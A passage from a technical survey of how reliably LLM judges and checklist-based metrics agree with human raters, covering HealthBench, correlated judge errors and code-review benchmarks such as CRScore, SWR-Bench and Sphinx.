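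When two physicians disagree, any judge must contradict one of them, which limits how well it can score. In HealthBench's own 2025 test, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the judge's score mainly reflects this human disagreement.

A rough calculation from the overall rates supports only part of that conclusion. If every case had two graders, one physician scored against the other would have a macro-F1 of about 0.68, and a judge that was right on every unanimous case could reach about 0.86. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was probably well below 0.86. Han and Kim's macro-F1 of 0.681 for five judges on HealthBench also suggests that judges fall short of what is possible, because it excludes ties between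 physicians.

Agreement is much higher when an answer is easy to check. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, individual judges agreed with each of two human graders on whether an answer was correct, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81. The two graders agreed with each other about as closely. When the two judges disagreed about an answer, the human graders disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges can therefore help find answers that need more human graders.

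### Items that do not help

A checklist can also make a judge agree less with people. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways: with a basic prompt, with the TICK prompt, with a prompt that considers possible answers, at half the length, at one and a half times the length, and with a round of revision by the model. GPT-4o and seven smaller models then used the checklists to judge responses from two data sets. One has 885 pairs of responses in which a person chose the better one, and the other has 250 responses that three experts rated from 1 to 5.

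The judges answered each checklist item and then gave their own overall verdict. The study therefore tested checklists as an aid to judgement, and its results may not apply to coverage scores, which come directly from the item answers.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tested whether judges need a checklist only for difficult cases. Each judge first evaluated a case ten times without a checklist, and received one only if its answers varied enough. The test covered 48 combinations of eight judges and six kinds of checklist. When judges compared pairs of responses, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 combinations, including all six for GPT-4o and none for four of the other judges. It made no significant difference in any combination when they rated single responses.

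No way of writing checklists was best for every judge, but when comparing pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports that a rubric raised a model's agreement with people's choices between sets of search results from 68.7% to 79.3% on 2,000 pairs. Leaving out the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, leaving out the detailed sub-criteria lowered it by 5.0, and weighting the criteria equally lowered it by only 0.3.

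To find the items that caused trouble, Furuhashi and colleagues removed items one at a time and ran the judge again. This takes many runs, so they used only their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They began with checklists that had moved its average score well towards or away from the human average, compared with using no checklist. For each item in these lists they calculated

$$\Delta = |\bar s_{\text{human}} - \bar s_{\text{full}}| - |\bar s_{\text{human}} - \bar s_{\text{removed}}|$$

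where the three averages are the human score, the judge's score with the full list, and its score without the item. Suppose people gave a response 4.0, while the judge gave it 2.5 with the full list and 3.0 without one item. Then Δ is 1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5. Removing the item brought the judge closer to people, so the item counts as harmful.

In the checklists that lowered alignment with people, 42.0% of the 9,157 items for pairs and 40.7% of the 1,472 items for single responses were harmful by this test. Most of the effects were small, and on pairs nearly half of the harmful items had a Δ below 0.1. The judge's answers vary from run to run, so even an item with no real effect would appear to help or harm slightly. A share near 40% is therefore weak evidence that so many items do damage.

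The classification is unstable. For one task, which asked for a more professional version of an email, four of the six checklists contained the question "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" The test classed that question as helpful in two checklists, harmful in one and neither in the fourth. Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from the other items or from chance.

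Furuhashi and colleagues then read the 204 harmful items with the largest effects and found 177 of them reasonable. For single responses, they found matches in human-written checklists for 75 of 102 harmful items, but for only 29 of 56 helpful ones. An item that a person would have written can evidently still make this judge's ratings agree less with human ratings. A small model may answer a sensible question wrongly or give one failed item too much weight in its overall rating. The experiment does not show whether a larger judge would have trouble with the same items.

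Filters can find some weak items without human ratings. *Prosa* (2026), a test based on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, filters items using the verdicts on 16 models' answers to 1,000 questions. It removes items that every model passes or every model fails, which cannot affect a ranking, and items whose verdict changes when the same judge grades the same answer three times. It also removes an item if the two best models fail it and the worst one passes. Such an item may be faulty, but it could also be correctly detecting a fault that only strong models have, such as excessive length.

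### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

One HealthBench item is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave two judges a response that consisted entirely of such questions, and both wrongly marked the item as met. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so even though it had correctly explained that the response failed.

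Shared errors make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine contradicted the human majority on 51 questions, although independent errors would have made this happen less than once. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

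More accurate judges can still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the preferred response in about 92% of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five weaker models, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. That experiment did not use checklists, but Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with rubrics. On the items where the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong, language models made the same error 96% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

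Some of these apparent errors are on items whose labels are disputed. Where Rao and Callison-Burch had several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items where Jev made its most confident errors.

Clearer instructions can make judges more consistent without making them agree more with human raters. Han and Kim found this when they had a model rewrite the most disputed criteria for news summaries. They ran the same test on health responses and conversations. As a control, the model rewrote the same number of other criteria. The table shows how rewriting the disputed criteria changed agreement compared with the original rubrics.

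| Material | Change in agreement between judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | -0.007 |
| Health responses (HealthBench) | -0.012 | -0.023 |
| Conversational replies (Topical-Chat) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Agreement with people was measured by Kendall correlation for summaries, macro-F1 for health responses and Spearman correlation for conversations. Only the rise in agreement between judges on summaries was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The control edits had almost no effect on agreement between judges on summaries, so the rise came from targeting the disputed criteria. On all three data sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the edits to disputed criteria than after the control edits, but the differences were within the margin of error. The HealthBench result is the least informative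 because the rewritten items covered only 15% of the cases.

The rewriting did not draw on human ratings, so Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean. Likewise, CheckEval produces higher agreement between judges, but this is not evidence that the judges are right.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measures how well three judges agree with each other and includes no human ratings. The judges graded 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 settings of the models' randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. They ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.72.

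Part of the gap is unsurprising, because models with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10 are easier to rank than responses from one model, which differ less in quality. The same effect may help explain why the judges agreed less on responses from better models. A similar pattern appears in *Autorubric*'s test of AI research systems, where the kappa between two judges was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the best.

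Song and colleagues argue that much of the judges' agreement is shallow. One of their examples is a business plan for a private tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10, although a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. When the instructions required the judges to recall relevant knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the plan 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

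Song and colleagues' broader evidence is less persuasive. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when they all had to use the same five headings, such as content and style. Song and colleagues conclude that most of the agreement comes from the shared structure rather than shared judgement. But people would probably also agree less if each used different criteria. The experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot show which of the judges' scores were better.

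In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five LLM judges and three people rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages on three rubrics. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

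On the last two rubrics, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. Only one rubric in the study, task quality, concerns requirements a rater can verify, so the contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics needs more tests.

The paper compares the average rating from a panel of judges with the average from two human raters, and uses the third human rater as a benchmark. Two judges were enough to match the third rater on task quality. Adding judges helped much less on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, where projections suggest that even an unlimited panel of similar judges would fall slightly short. Averaging removes the judges' random errors but not a preference they share.

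Judges tend to grade more strictly than human raters. On six of seven data sets with graded items, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all three language models gave lower average grades than people. For learner essays, human raters put 36% of their grades in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when experts found that a response failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the judges were stricter than the experts about what counts as meeting an item. The paper suggests that judges and experts treat partly met items differently.

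Human raters may also follow conventions that the written rubric omits. For example, they might give a learner's essay the top grade even if it does not read like a native speaker's work. Rao and Callison-Burch consider this a possible explanation, but one result does not fit it. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, was given the same criteria and matched the essay grades 51.0% of the time, almost as often as human raters matched each other (51.4%).

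### When the human rating may be wrong

Low agreement with human ratings does not always mean that a checklist is poor. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that some items are sound but appear harmful because overall human ratings are inconsistent. In the data set with ratings from 1 to 5, the correlation between the experts was only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Many of the apparently harmful items also matched criteria written by humans.

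Random inconsistency in human ratings cannot explain why a checklist would lower a judge's average agreement with people, because it lowers expected agreement with or without a checklist. A consistent bias shared by the human raters and the judge could explain it. If both favoured confident writing, for example, a checklist could correct the judge's bias and so lower its agreement with the raters. This is possible, but the study did not test it.

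HealthBench's physicians answered the same items as the judge, so if a judge contradicts both physicians on an item, an inconsistent overall rating cannot be the reason.

Having people answer the checklist only partly explains why the judge and human raters disagree. If their answers match the judge's but the resulting score differs from people's overall ratings, the checklist may omit or misweight something readers value, or readers may have missed something it covers. Agreement statistics cannot show which explanation is correct. In the tutoring example, checking the 2021 policy would settle the question, but collecting more ratings would not.

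## Code review comments: overlap and coverage tested against people

Running tests can check a program but can't show whether a review comment is worth reading, so studies of review metrics compare scores with people's judgements. Their results depend heavily on what they ask people to judge.

### Why one reference comment is a poor answer key

A code change can have several faults, and a reviewer may mention any of them. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a change that checks whether an identifier, converted to text, consists entirely of zeros. The human reviewer considered whether the conversion would slow the program down. A model's comment called the check odd, because such an identifier is uncommon, and suggested testing for a missing or empty value instead. Both comments are valid, but they concern different things, so the model's comment has a BLEU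 score of only 0.0458. Adding a second human comment as a reference would help only if it raised the same point as the model's.

Some references also rely on information missing from the data set. One is an instruction to import an existing definition from another file, but a model given only the change has no access to that file.

Overlap metrics can fail even when the reference makes the right point. In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people scored 5,164 comments written by four automatic reviewers. They rated "Unnecessary call to super" excellent because it meant the same as the reference, "We don't need super here", but its BLEU score was 17.53 out of 100. Another reference, "swallow?", was an objection to code that catches an error and silently ignores it. One automatic reviewer's comment, "stringbuilder?", had nothing to do with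 that problem but had a BLEU score of 70.71.

The second score comes from smoothing. Each comment consists of a word and a question mark, and only the question marks match, so the single-word precision is 1/2. Smoothing adds one to the matches and totals for longer runs, which changes the pair precision from 0/1 to 1/2. The comments are too short to contain runs of three or four, so those precisions change from 0/0 to 1. The product of the four precisions is 1/4, and the score is its fourth root, 0.7071.

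Jiang and colleagues then had ChatGPT grade each comment by comparing its meaning with the reference. These grades had a correlation of 0.47 with human scores, compared with 0.22 for existing metrics. The method handles differences in wording, but a valid comment about a different fault still does not match the reference.

### How CRScore works

CRScore replaces the reference comment with a list of things a review of the change might address. Most of the list comes from Magicoder, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, which Naik and colleagues trained on claims that GPT-4 wrote for 1,000 code changes. Some claims describe the change itself, and others describe its possible effects, such as older code no longer working. The rest of the list comes from static analysers, which examine code without running it and detect problems such as unused variables and overly long functions. CRScore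 covers Python, Java and JavaScript, with a separate analyser for each.

A second, smaller model converts every list entry and every sentence of the review into a vector, leaving out common words. The similarity *s* of an entry and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and they match if it exceeds a threshold τ of 0.7314. With *P* for the list and *R* for the review's sentences, the metric computes

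$$\text{Con} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{p \in P} s(p,r) > \tau\right], \qquad \text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{r \in R} s(p,r) > \tau\right]$$

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Con} \cdot \text{Comp}}{\text{Con} + \text{Comp}}$$

Conciseness (Con) is the share of the review's sentences that match an entry, so it is a form of precision. Comprehensiveness (Comp) is the share of entries that the review addresses, a coverage score that uses a similarity threshold instead of the judge's verdicts. Relevance (Rel) is the harmonic mean of the two. If the list has five entries and a review has three sentences, two of which each match a different entry, its conciseness is 0.67, its comprehensiveness is 0.40 and its relevance is 0.50.

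The threshold is the average similarity between a sentence in GPT-3.5's reviews and the closest list entry, computed on 9,869 changes outside the human evaluation. It is a crude substitute for judging each match directly. Compared with annotators' marks of which entries each review addressed, it found 69% of the true matches, but only 52% of the matches it reported were correct.

### CRScore against two annotators

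Naik and colleagues sampled 300 code changes, 100 in each language, and discarded seven that turned out to be in a different language. Nine systems reviewed each change, including GPT-3.5 and a search tool that copies the comment on the most similar old change. Two student co-authors rated these reviews and the human reference comments from 1 to 5 for conciseness, comprehensiveness and relevance. They agreed closely on the 100 reviews that both rated, with an alpha of 0.85 to 0.89.

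The table gives Spearman correlations with the annotators' relevance ratings. The two judges read the change and the review and gave a single grade.

| Metric | Single reviews | Ranking of the nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00 | -0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Magicoder as judge | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| CRScore | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.61 | 0.98 |

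BLEU disagreed with the annotators' ranking even when averaged over the full test set of about 10,000 changes, although averaging over many texts usually makes overlap metrics more reliable. CodeReviewer, a model trained on review comments, had the highest BLEU score of the nine systems, and a simple neural network trained on the same comments had the second highest. The annotators ranked these two systems fifth and eighth. They ranked Llama 3 8B second, though it had the lowest BLEU score. The two trained systems probably scored well on BLEU because they had learned the style of the references.

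A single grade from a strong model agreed best with the annotators. A list of claims helped with a weaker model. Magicoder's own grades had a correlation of 0.27 with the annotators' ratings, while the metric built on its claims reached 0.54. This fits the CheckEval results, in which checklists helped most with judges that handled rating scales badly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because CRScore's version of Magicoder had also learned from GPT-4 and had help from the analysers. CRScore runs the language model only once per code change, however many reviews it scores.

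The ratings confirm that the references are a weak standard. Human reference comments averaged 2.13 for relevance, barely above the nine systems' average of 1.99 and well below GPT-3.5's 2.90. They averaged 1.88 for comprehensiveness, on a scale where 2 means the review covers at least one entry and 3 means it covers about half, so a typical reference covers only a small part of what a reviewer could have said.

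However, CRScore undervalues these human comments, ranking them eighth among the ten sources of reviews, while the annotators' relevance ratings rank them fifth. The correlations in the table do not reflect this error because they exclude the references, which overlap metrics would automatically score as perfect. CRScore is therefore a poor tool for comparing human reviewers with automatic ones.

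### Did the annotators grade with the metric's own answer key?

The annotators first corrected CRScore's list, removing claims that were wrong or that they could not verify and adding missing ones. They could also drop entries they considered unnecessary. They then rated the reviews with the corrected list in front of them. This may favour CRScore, which is built on almost the same list.

Naik and colleagues reply that the corrected list differs from the one CRScore uses, and that the GPT-4o judge saw neither list but still agreed with the annotators more closely than CRScore did. The judge's closer agreement is good evidence that the ratings do not merely reproduce CRScore's output. The difference between the lists is weaker evidence, because the annotators judged 82.6% of the model's claims correct and added few new ones, between 2.5% and 8.9% of the original number depending on the language.

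The rating instructions are a bigger problem. They defined comprehensiveness by how much of the list a review covered, and required the relevance rating to lie between the other two. The annotators were in effect estimating a coverage score by hand. The experiment shows that CRScore approximates such an estimate fairly well and that BLEU does not, but it doesn't show that developers prefer reviews that cover more of the list. Some entries on the list only describe the change, for example that it adds two import statements, and few programmers need that in a review.

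Naik and colleagues also examined the metric's worst errors, including 16 reviews that annotators gave the top relevance rating but that scored in CRScore's lowest fifth. The lists for these changes were short, averaging 2.4 entries compared with 4.8 overall, and the reviews were often brief. One review, "Why do we need these imports?", scored zero because so few of its words carry meaning on their own.

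The opposite error was more common. In 98 cases, a review with the lowest human rating scored in the top fifth. Of these reviews, 45% quoted code, compared with 28% of all reviews. One asked whether a variable should be `module_name.encode('ascii')` when the change had already set it to that, yet the review received the highest possible score. The quoted code made the question resemble a true claim about the change. CRScore can't detect this kind of false alarm because its precision measures whether a review stays on topic, not whether its criticism is correct.

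### Verdicts on known defects

A judge model can check more directly whether a review reports a particular fault. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. The answer key for each task lists the defects that human reviewers raised, 2.4 on average. A language model extracted these defects from the discussions, and developers checked the result.

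To choose a metric for the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested four candidates on a tenth of the model-generated comments. Four experienced developers determined what share of the listed defects the comments identified. The first two candidates, BLEU and ROUGE-L, compared the comments with the reference annotations. In the third, a judge model graded the comments' general quality, including usefulness and clarity. In the fourth, the judge decided separately for each listed defect whether the comments identified it. The table shows each method's agreement with the developers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. The ranges cover three judges: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

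| Method | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 |
| Judge, one quality score | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Judge, defect by defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The defect-by-defect method did best with every judge, but the comparison favours it because the developers' figure was also a defect hit rate, which no other method was meant to measure. A judge that gave a high grade to a clear and useful comment about an unlisted problem would agree less with the developers' figure, even if the grade was reasonable.

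The choice of statistic also lowers the scores of the overlap metrics, because quadratic weighted kappa, unlike a rank correlation, penalises a difference in scale. If four reviews have hit rates of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the order is identical, but the weighted kappa is only 0.09 because the BLEU scores are so low. Real BLEU scores for review comments are usually low too. The figures of 0.21 and 0.27 therefore show that BLEU and ROUGE-L cannot replace a hit rate, but may understate how well the two metrics rank reviews. CRScore's evaluation avoids this problem by using rank correlations, and BLEU did even worse there.

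*SWR-Bench* (2025), which introduced the defect-by-defect method, includes a less circular test. Experts chose which of two review reports they preferred, and the method matched their choices better than BLEU, ROUGE-L or a judge's general quality score did. The benchmark also compared single verdicts from three experts and three judge setups on 100 review reports. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of raters, human or model. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than their agreement with the experts, because all three setups used Gemini 2.5 models and two used the same one.

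These kappas are as high as the better results from other fields, probably because the question is narrow. The judge only has to decide whether a comment describes a known defect, not find the defect or weigh its importance. Sphinx, a benchmark that scores pull request reviews by checklist, also gives the judge specific points to look for.

### Counting false alarms

A hit rate leaves out everything else in a review. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports what about 50 senior reviewers at a large online video company wanted from an automatic reviewer. Their first priority was catching critical bugs, but they also wanted few false alarms, and one sentiment was that "even one false positive can erode trust".

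Lu and colleagues therefore use two measures together. They collected 45 faults that had caused the company financial losses and traced each one to the merge request (another name for a pull request) that introduced it. Key Bug Inclusion is the percentage of these merge requests in which the automatic reviewer reports the fault. The False Alarm Rate is the percentage of comments that are irrelevant or wrong, averaged over the merge requests. They combine the two measures into an index that works like an F-score, with Key Bug Inclusion as the recall and 100 minus the False Alarm Rate as the precision.

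The table compares two older systems with three versions of Lu and colleagues' system. In some versions, an additional model call removes comments that it rates as doubtful.

| Reviewer | Key bugs found, of 45 | False Alarm Rate | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | 0 | 97.8% | 0 |
| LLaMA-Reviewer | 1 | 97.6% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no screening | 14 | 87.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with screening | 9 | 75.4% | 22.1 |
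| Llama 3.1 70B, with screening | 1 | 37.0% | 4.3 |

The last row shows why neither measure is enough alone. The smaller Llama model has by far the lowest False Alarm Rate because it rarely comments, but it misses 44 of the 45 bugs. For the larger model, screening raises the combined index but loses five of the 14 bugs. That may not be worthwhile at a company whose most serious incidents cost more than $350,000 each. The index gives the two measures equal weight, but people who use the reviewer may not. With only 45 bugs, each one changes the detection rate by 2.2 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

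The two older systems, LLaMA-Reviewer and CodeReviewer, come from a line of research that mostly used BLEU to measure progress. Although together they found only one key bug, LLaMA-Reviewer has the highest reported BLEU (0.057) of the systems Naik and colleagues list for the test set they used, and CodeReviewer has the second highest.

Some of the comments this study counts as false alarms may report real bugs. One setup found none of the 45 bugs and had a False Alarm Rate of 46.67%, which is 21 out of 45. That is the result if it commented on 21 merge requests, every comment counted as a false alarm, and the 24 merge requests without comments counted as zero. The other published rates fit the same rule. Any comment that doesn't report the recorded bug therefore seems to count as a false alarm, even if it reports another real bug. The merge requests added 417 lines on average, so some of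 them could easily contain one.

Longer lists of known problems reduce this error but don't remove it. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. They found 41 concerns missing from that list, each raised by at least three automatic reviewers. Each time experts reviewed the same pull requests again, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Some of the 41 concerns may be mistakes that the tools share, but any that are real also make a reviewer's recall look too high, because recall is measured against a list that is too short.

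The alternative is to have a judge decide whether each unlisted comment is useful, which is much harder than matching it to a known defect. For example, a human annotator for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) labelled as noise a comment warning that some new code needed Python 2.7 or later. The warning is accurate, but it matters only if the project still supports older versions. *CR-Bench-v2* tested statistically whether its judge could replace its human annotators, with a tolerance that allows for the practical benefits of automation. The judge could replace none of them at a tolerance of 0.2 or less, 67% at 0.3, and all of them only at 0.5.

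### Developers' actions as ground truth

If developers change their code in response to a review comment, the comment was probably useful. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports how developers at Beko, a home appliance maker, responded to comments from an automatic reviewer based on GPT-4 Turbo. The tool was available to 238 employees and reviewed 1,568 pull requests in the three projects studied. Developers had to give every comment a final status before they could merge the code.

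Karakaya, Torun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice*, tested judge models on 2,604 of these comments. They counted a comment as useful if developers had marked it as fixed (1,733 comments) and as not useful if developers had marked it "wontFix" (871). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 each judged the comments with two kinds of prompt, one that followed G-Eval and one that simply asked for a judgement. Each kind had a yes-or-no version and a version with grades from 0 to 4. The judges saw the title, description and code of the pull request.

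Agreement with the developers ranged from 44% to 62%, below the 67% that a judge would have reached by calling every comment useful. Karakaya and colleagues call this agreement moderate, which overstates it. For the G-Eval prompt with grades, the paper also reports the Matthews correlation, which is 0 when verdicts and labels are unrelated. It was between -0.06 and 0.01 for the three models.

The graded prompts did better than the yes-or-no prompts with every model, by up to 14 points. Karakaya and colleagues suggest that grades help a judge express borderline cases. A simpler explanation is that any grade of 1 or above counted as useful, although 1 stood for low usefulness, so the judges chose the more common label more often. In the setup with the highest agreement, GPT-4.1 mini labelled about nine in ten comments useful, and developers had fixed no larger a share of those than of all comments.

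Either the judges cannot recognise a useful comment, or the developers' labels do not measure usefulness. A director of software engineering at Beko gave two reasons for doubting the labels. Developers sometimes choose "wontFix" quickly because, in the director's words, "the priority is often getting the change into production". They also know about safeguards elsewhere in the system that make a technically correct comment unnecessary, and a judge given only the change has no information about these. This is one person's account, and no independent experts rated the comments, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. The study also tested overall verdicts on usefulness, not coverage of a list. A near-zero correlation with developers' labels therefore does not prove that a metric is bad, and a high correlation might partly reflect the effect of deadlines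 on the labels.

CodeReviewBench nevertheless uses developers' actions as its standard, on a far larger scale. It covers more than 500,000 public pull requests reviewed by 18 tools. For each pull request, a judge model lists the tool's suggestions and the problems that developers fixed afterwards, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had suggested. The judge's task is easier than in the Beko study, because it identifies what developers did instead of predicting whether they would find a comment useful. Experts repeated 125 of the matching decisions and agreed with the judge on 85.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.71.

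Zhang and colleagues also had experts assess 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how the developers had responded. The tools' accuracy as judged by the experts had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with their precision as measured by developers' actions. This is compatible with the Beko results, because a developer in a hurry may ignore a good comment from any tool, and such errors partly cancel when the score is an average over thousands of pull requests. However, the experts assessed only about 14 comments per tool, and two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

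In more than half of the pull requests, nobody commented or changed the code after the automatic review. This could mean that the review was useless or that nobody read it, so the benchmark excludes these pull requests.

Developers and experts agree less about what a tool has missed. Zhang and colleagues compared their rankings of 11 tools with rankings based on the 50 pull requests that had expert lists. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.69 for precision but at -0.05 for the F-score, which also depends on recall. Experts list every issue they can find, while developers fix the ones that matter to them at the time. A tool can therefore rank high for coverage by one standard and low by the other, even when the judge matches every comment correctly.

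## Sphinx: a checklist coverage score for pull requests

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark for pull request review in which a language model writes the faulty code, the reference review and the checklist, and then grades other models' reviews. It doesn't rely on experts' lists of issues or developers' actions. The method needs no human reviewers, so it can produce tens of thousands of examples. However, one model, GPT-4o, apparently did all of this work, so its mistakes and biases can affect every step.

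### From a merged change to a checklist

Zhang and colleagues collected about 200,000 pull requests from popular GitHub projects in Java, JavaScript, C++, C# and Python. They kept those that developers had merged, that changed a single file and that were short enough for most models to read. GPT-4o then processed each one in four steps:

1. It reads the description, the discussion and the merged change, and writes an instruction that states the problem and the edit required.
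2. It receives this instruction and the original file, and writes its own version of the change. The prompt doesn't ask for mistakes, so any faults are ones the model made while trying to solve the problem.
3. It compares its version with the merged code and writes review comments on the differences. If the two versions are equally good, it writes "No comment."
4. It turns the review into a checklist by splitting each comment into the smallest steps a programmer could act on.

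About 45,000 pull requests remained, of which 2,500 became the benchmark and 41,700 became training data. The model being tested receives the description, the original file and GPT-4o's version of the change, but not the merged code. The judge receives the checklist and the model's review, without any code, and returns only the number of items that the review mentions or addresses.

This procedure treats the merged code as the standard, although a difference from it may be a matter of taste. In one example, a pull request to the open-source project Feast dealt with a configuration class for a database. The two checklist items were a stricter type for the text fields and explanatory comments on two of them. A reviewer could suggest both, but could also reasonably approve the change without either. A review by an ordinary GPT model only described the change and so addressed neither item, while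 a review by a model trained on Sphinx data addressed both.

The two reviews also disagree about whether the new class extends an existing one, so at least one is wrong. The judge cannot tell which because it does not have the code.

The checklist prompt may introduce its own errors because it requires a list that reflects the review but also covers at least eight areas, including security and tests. This could lead GPT-4o to generate unsupported items for areas the review didn't cover.

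### What the score counts

For each language, the benchmark has 450 faulty changes and 50 clean ones. The score is

$$\text{score} = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\frac{S_i}{N_i} \;+\; 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} C_j$$

where $N_i$ is the number of items for faulty change *i* and $S_i$ is the number that the review addresses. $C_j$ is 1 if the review of clean change *j* makes no suggestion, and 0 otherwise. Clean changes are a tenth of the set and have a tenth of the weight, so every change counts equally. The published figures multiply the score by 100 and average it over the five languages.

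A program that always answered "No comment" would address no items but succeed on every clean change, so it would score 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, or 10 out of 100. StarCoder, the lowest-scoring model in the published results, got 14.8, only 4.8 points more.

The paper does not report scores for faulty and clean changes separately, which makes the totals hard to interpret. GPT-4.1, which scored 34.2, could have addressed 38.0% of the checklist items on faulty changes and commented on every clean one, or addressed only 26.9% and stayed silent on every clean one. Clean changes alone can make two models' scores differ by as much as 10 points.

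Because the score is the share of checklist items that a review covers, false alarms on faulty changes do not lower the score. A single suggestion on a clean change reduces the score for that change from one to zero, but only one change in ten is clean. A model that cannot tell whether a change is faulty is therefore likely to score higher if it comments.

Deployed reviewers have different priorities. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's own code reviewer, which comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's coding agent and stays silent on the rest. They put precision before recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. If *P* is the probability that a comment is correct, its expected value is

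$$P \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and the trust lost through a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10 minutes. Then a comment is worth making only if it has at least a 29% chance of being correct. Under the Sphinx score, a comment on a faulty change is worth making if it has any chance of matching a checklist item.

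SWR-Bench shows how much this can matter. Half of its 1,000 pull requests are clean, and it counts every comment that matches no recorded problem as false. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, used it to test 14 combinations of review tool and language model, including these two:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Recall | Precision | F-score |
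|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Review with DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0 | 28.4% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.4% |

Hybrid-Review with DeepSeek-R1, which also gives the model a static analyser's report, had the highest recall of the 14 combinations. A coverage score without a penalty for false alarms would rank it first, although about 97% of its comments matched no recorded problem. Some of these comments may report real problems that nobody recorded, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in precision.

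### Where coverage and overlap disagree

Zhang and colleagues also report ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that counts only single words. The reference text for these metrics appears to be GPT-4o's review from step 3, which is also the source of the checklist.

| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 2.5 | 3.3 | 25.2 |
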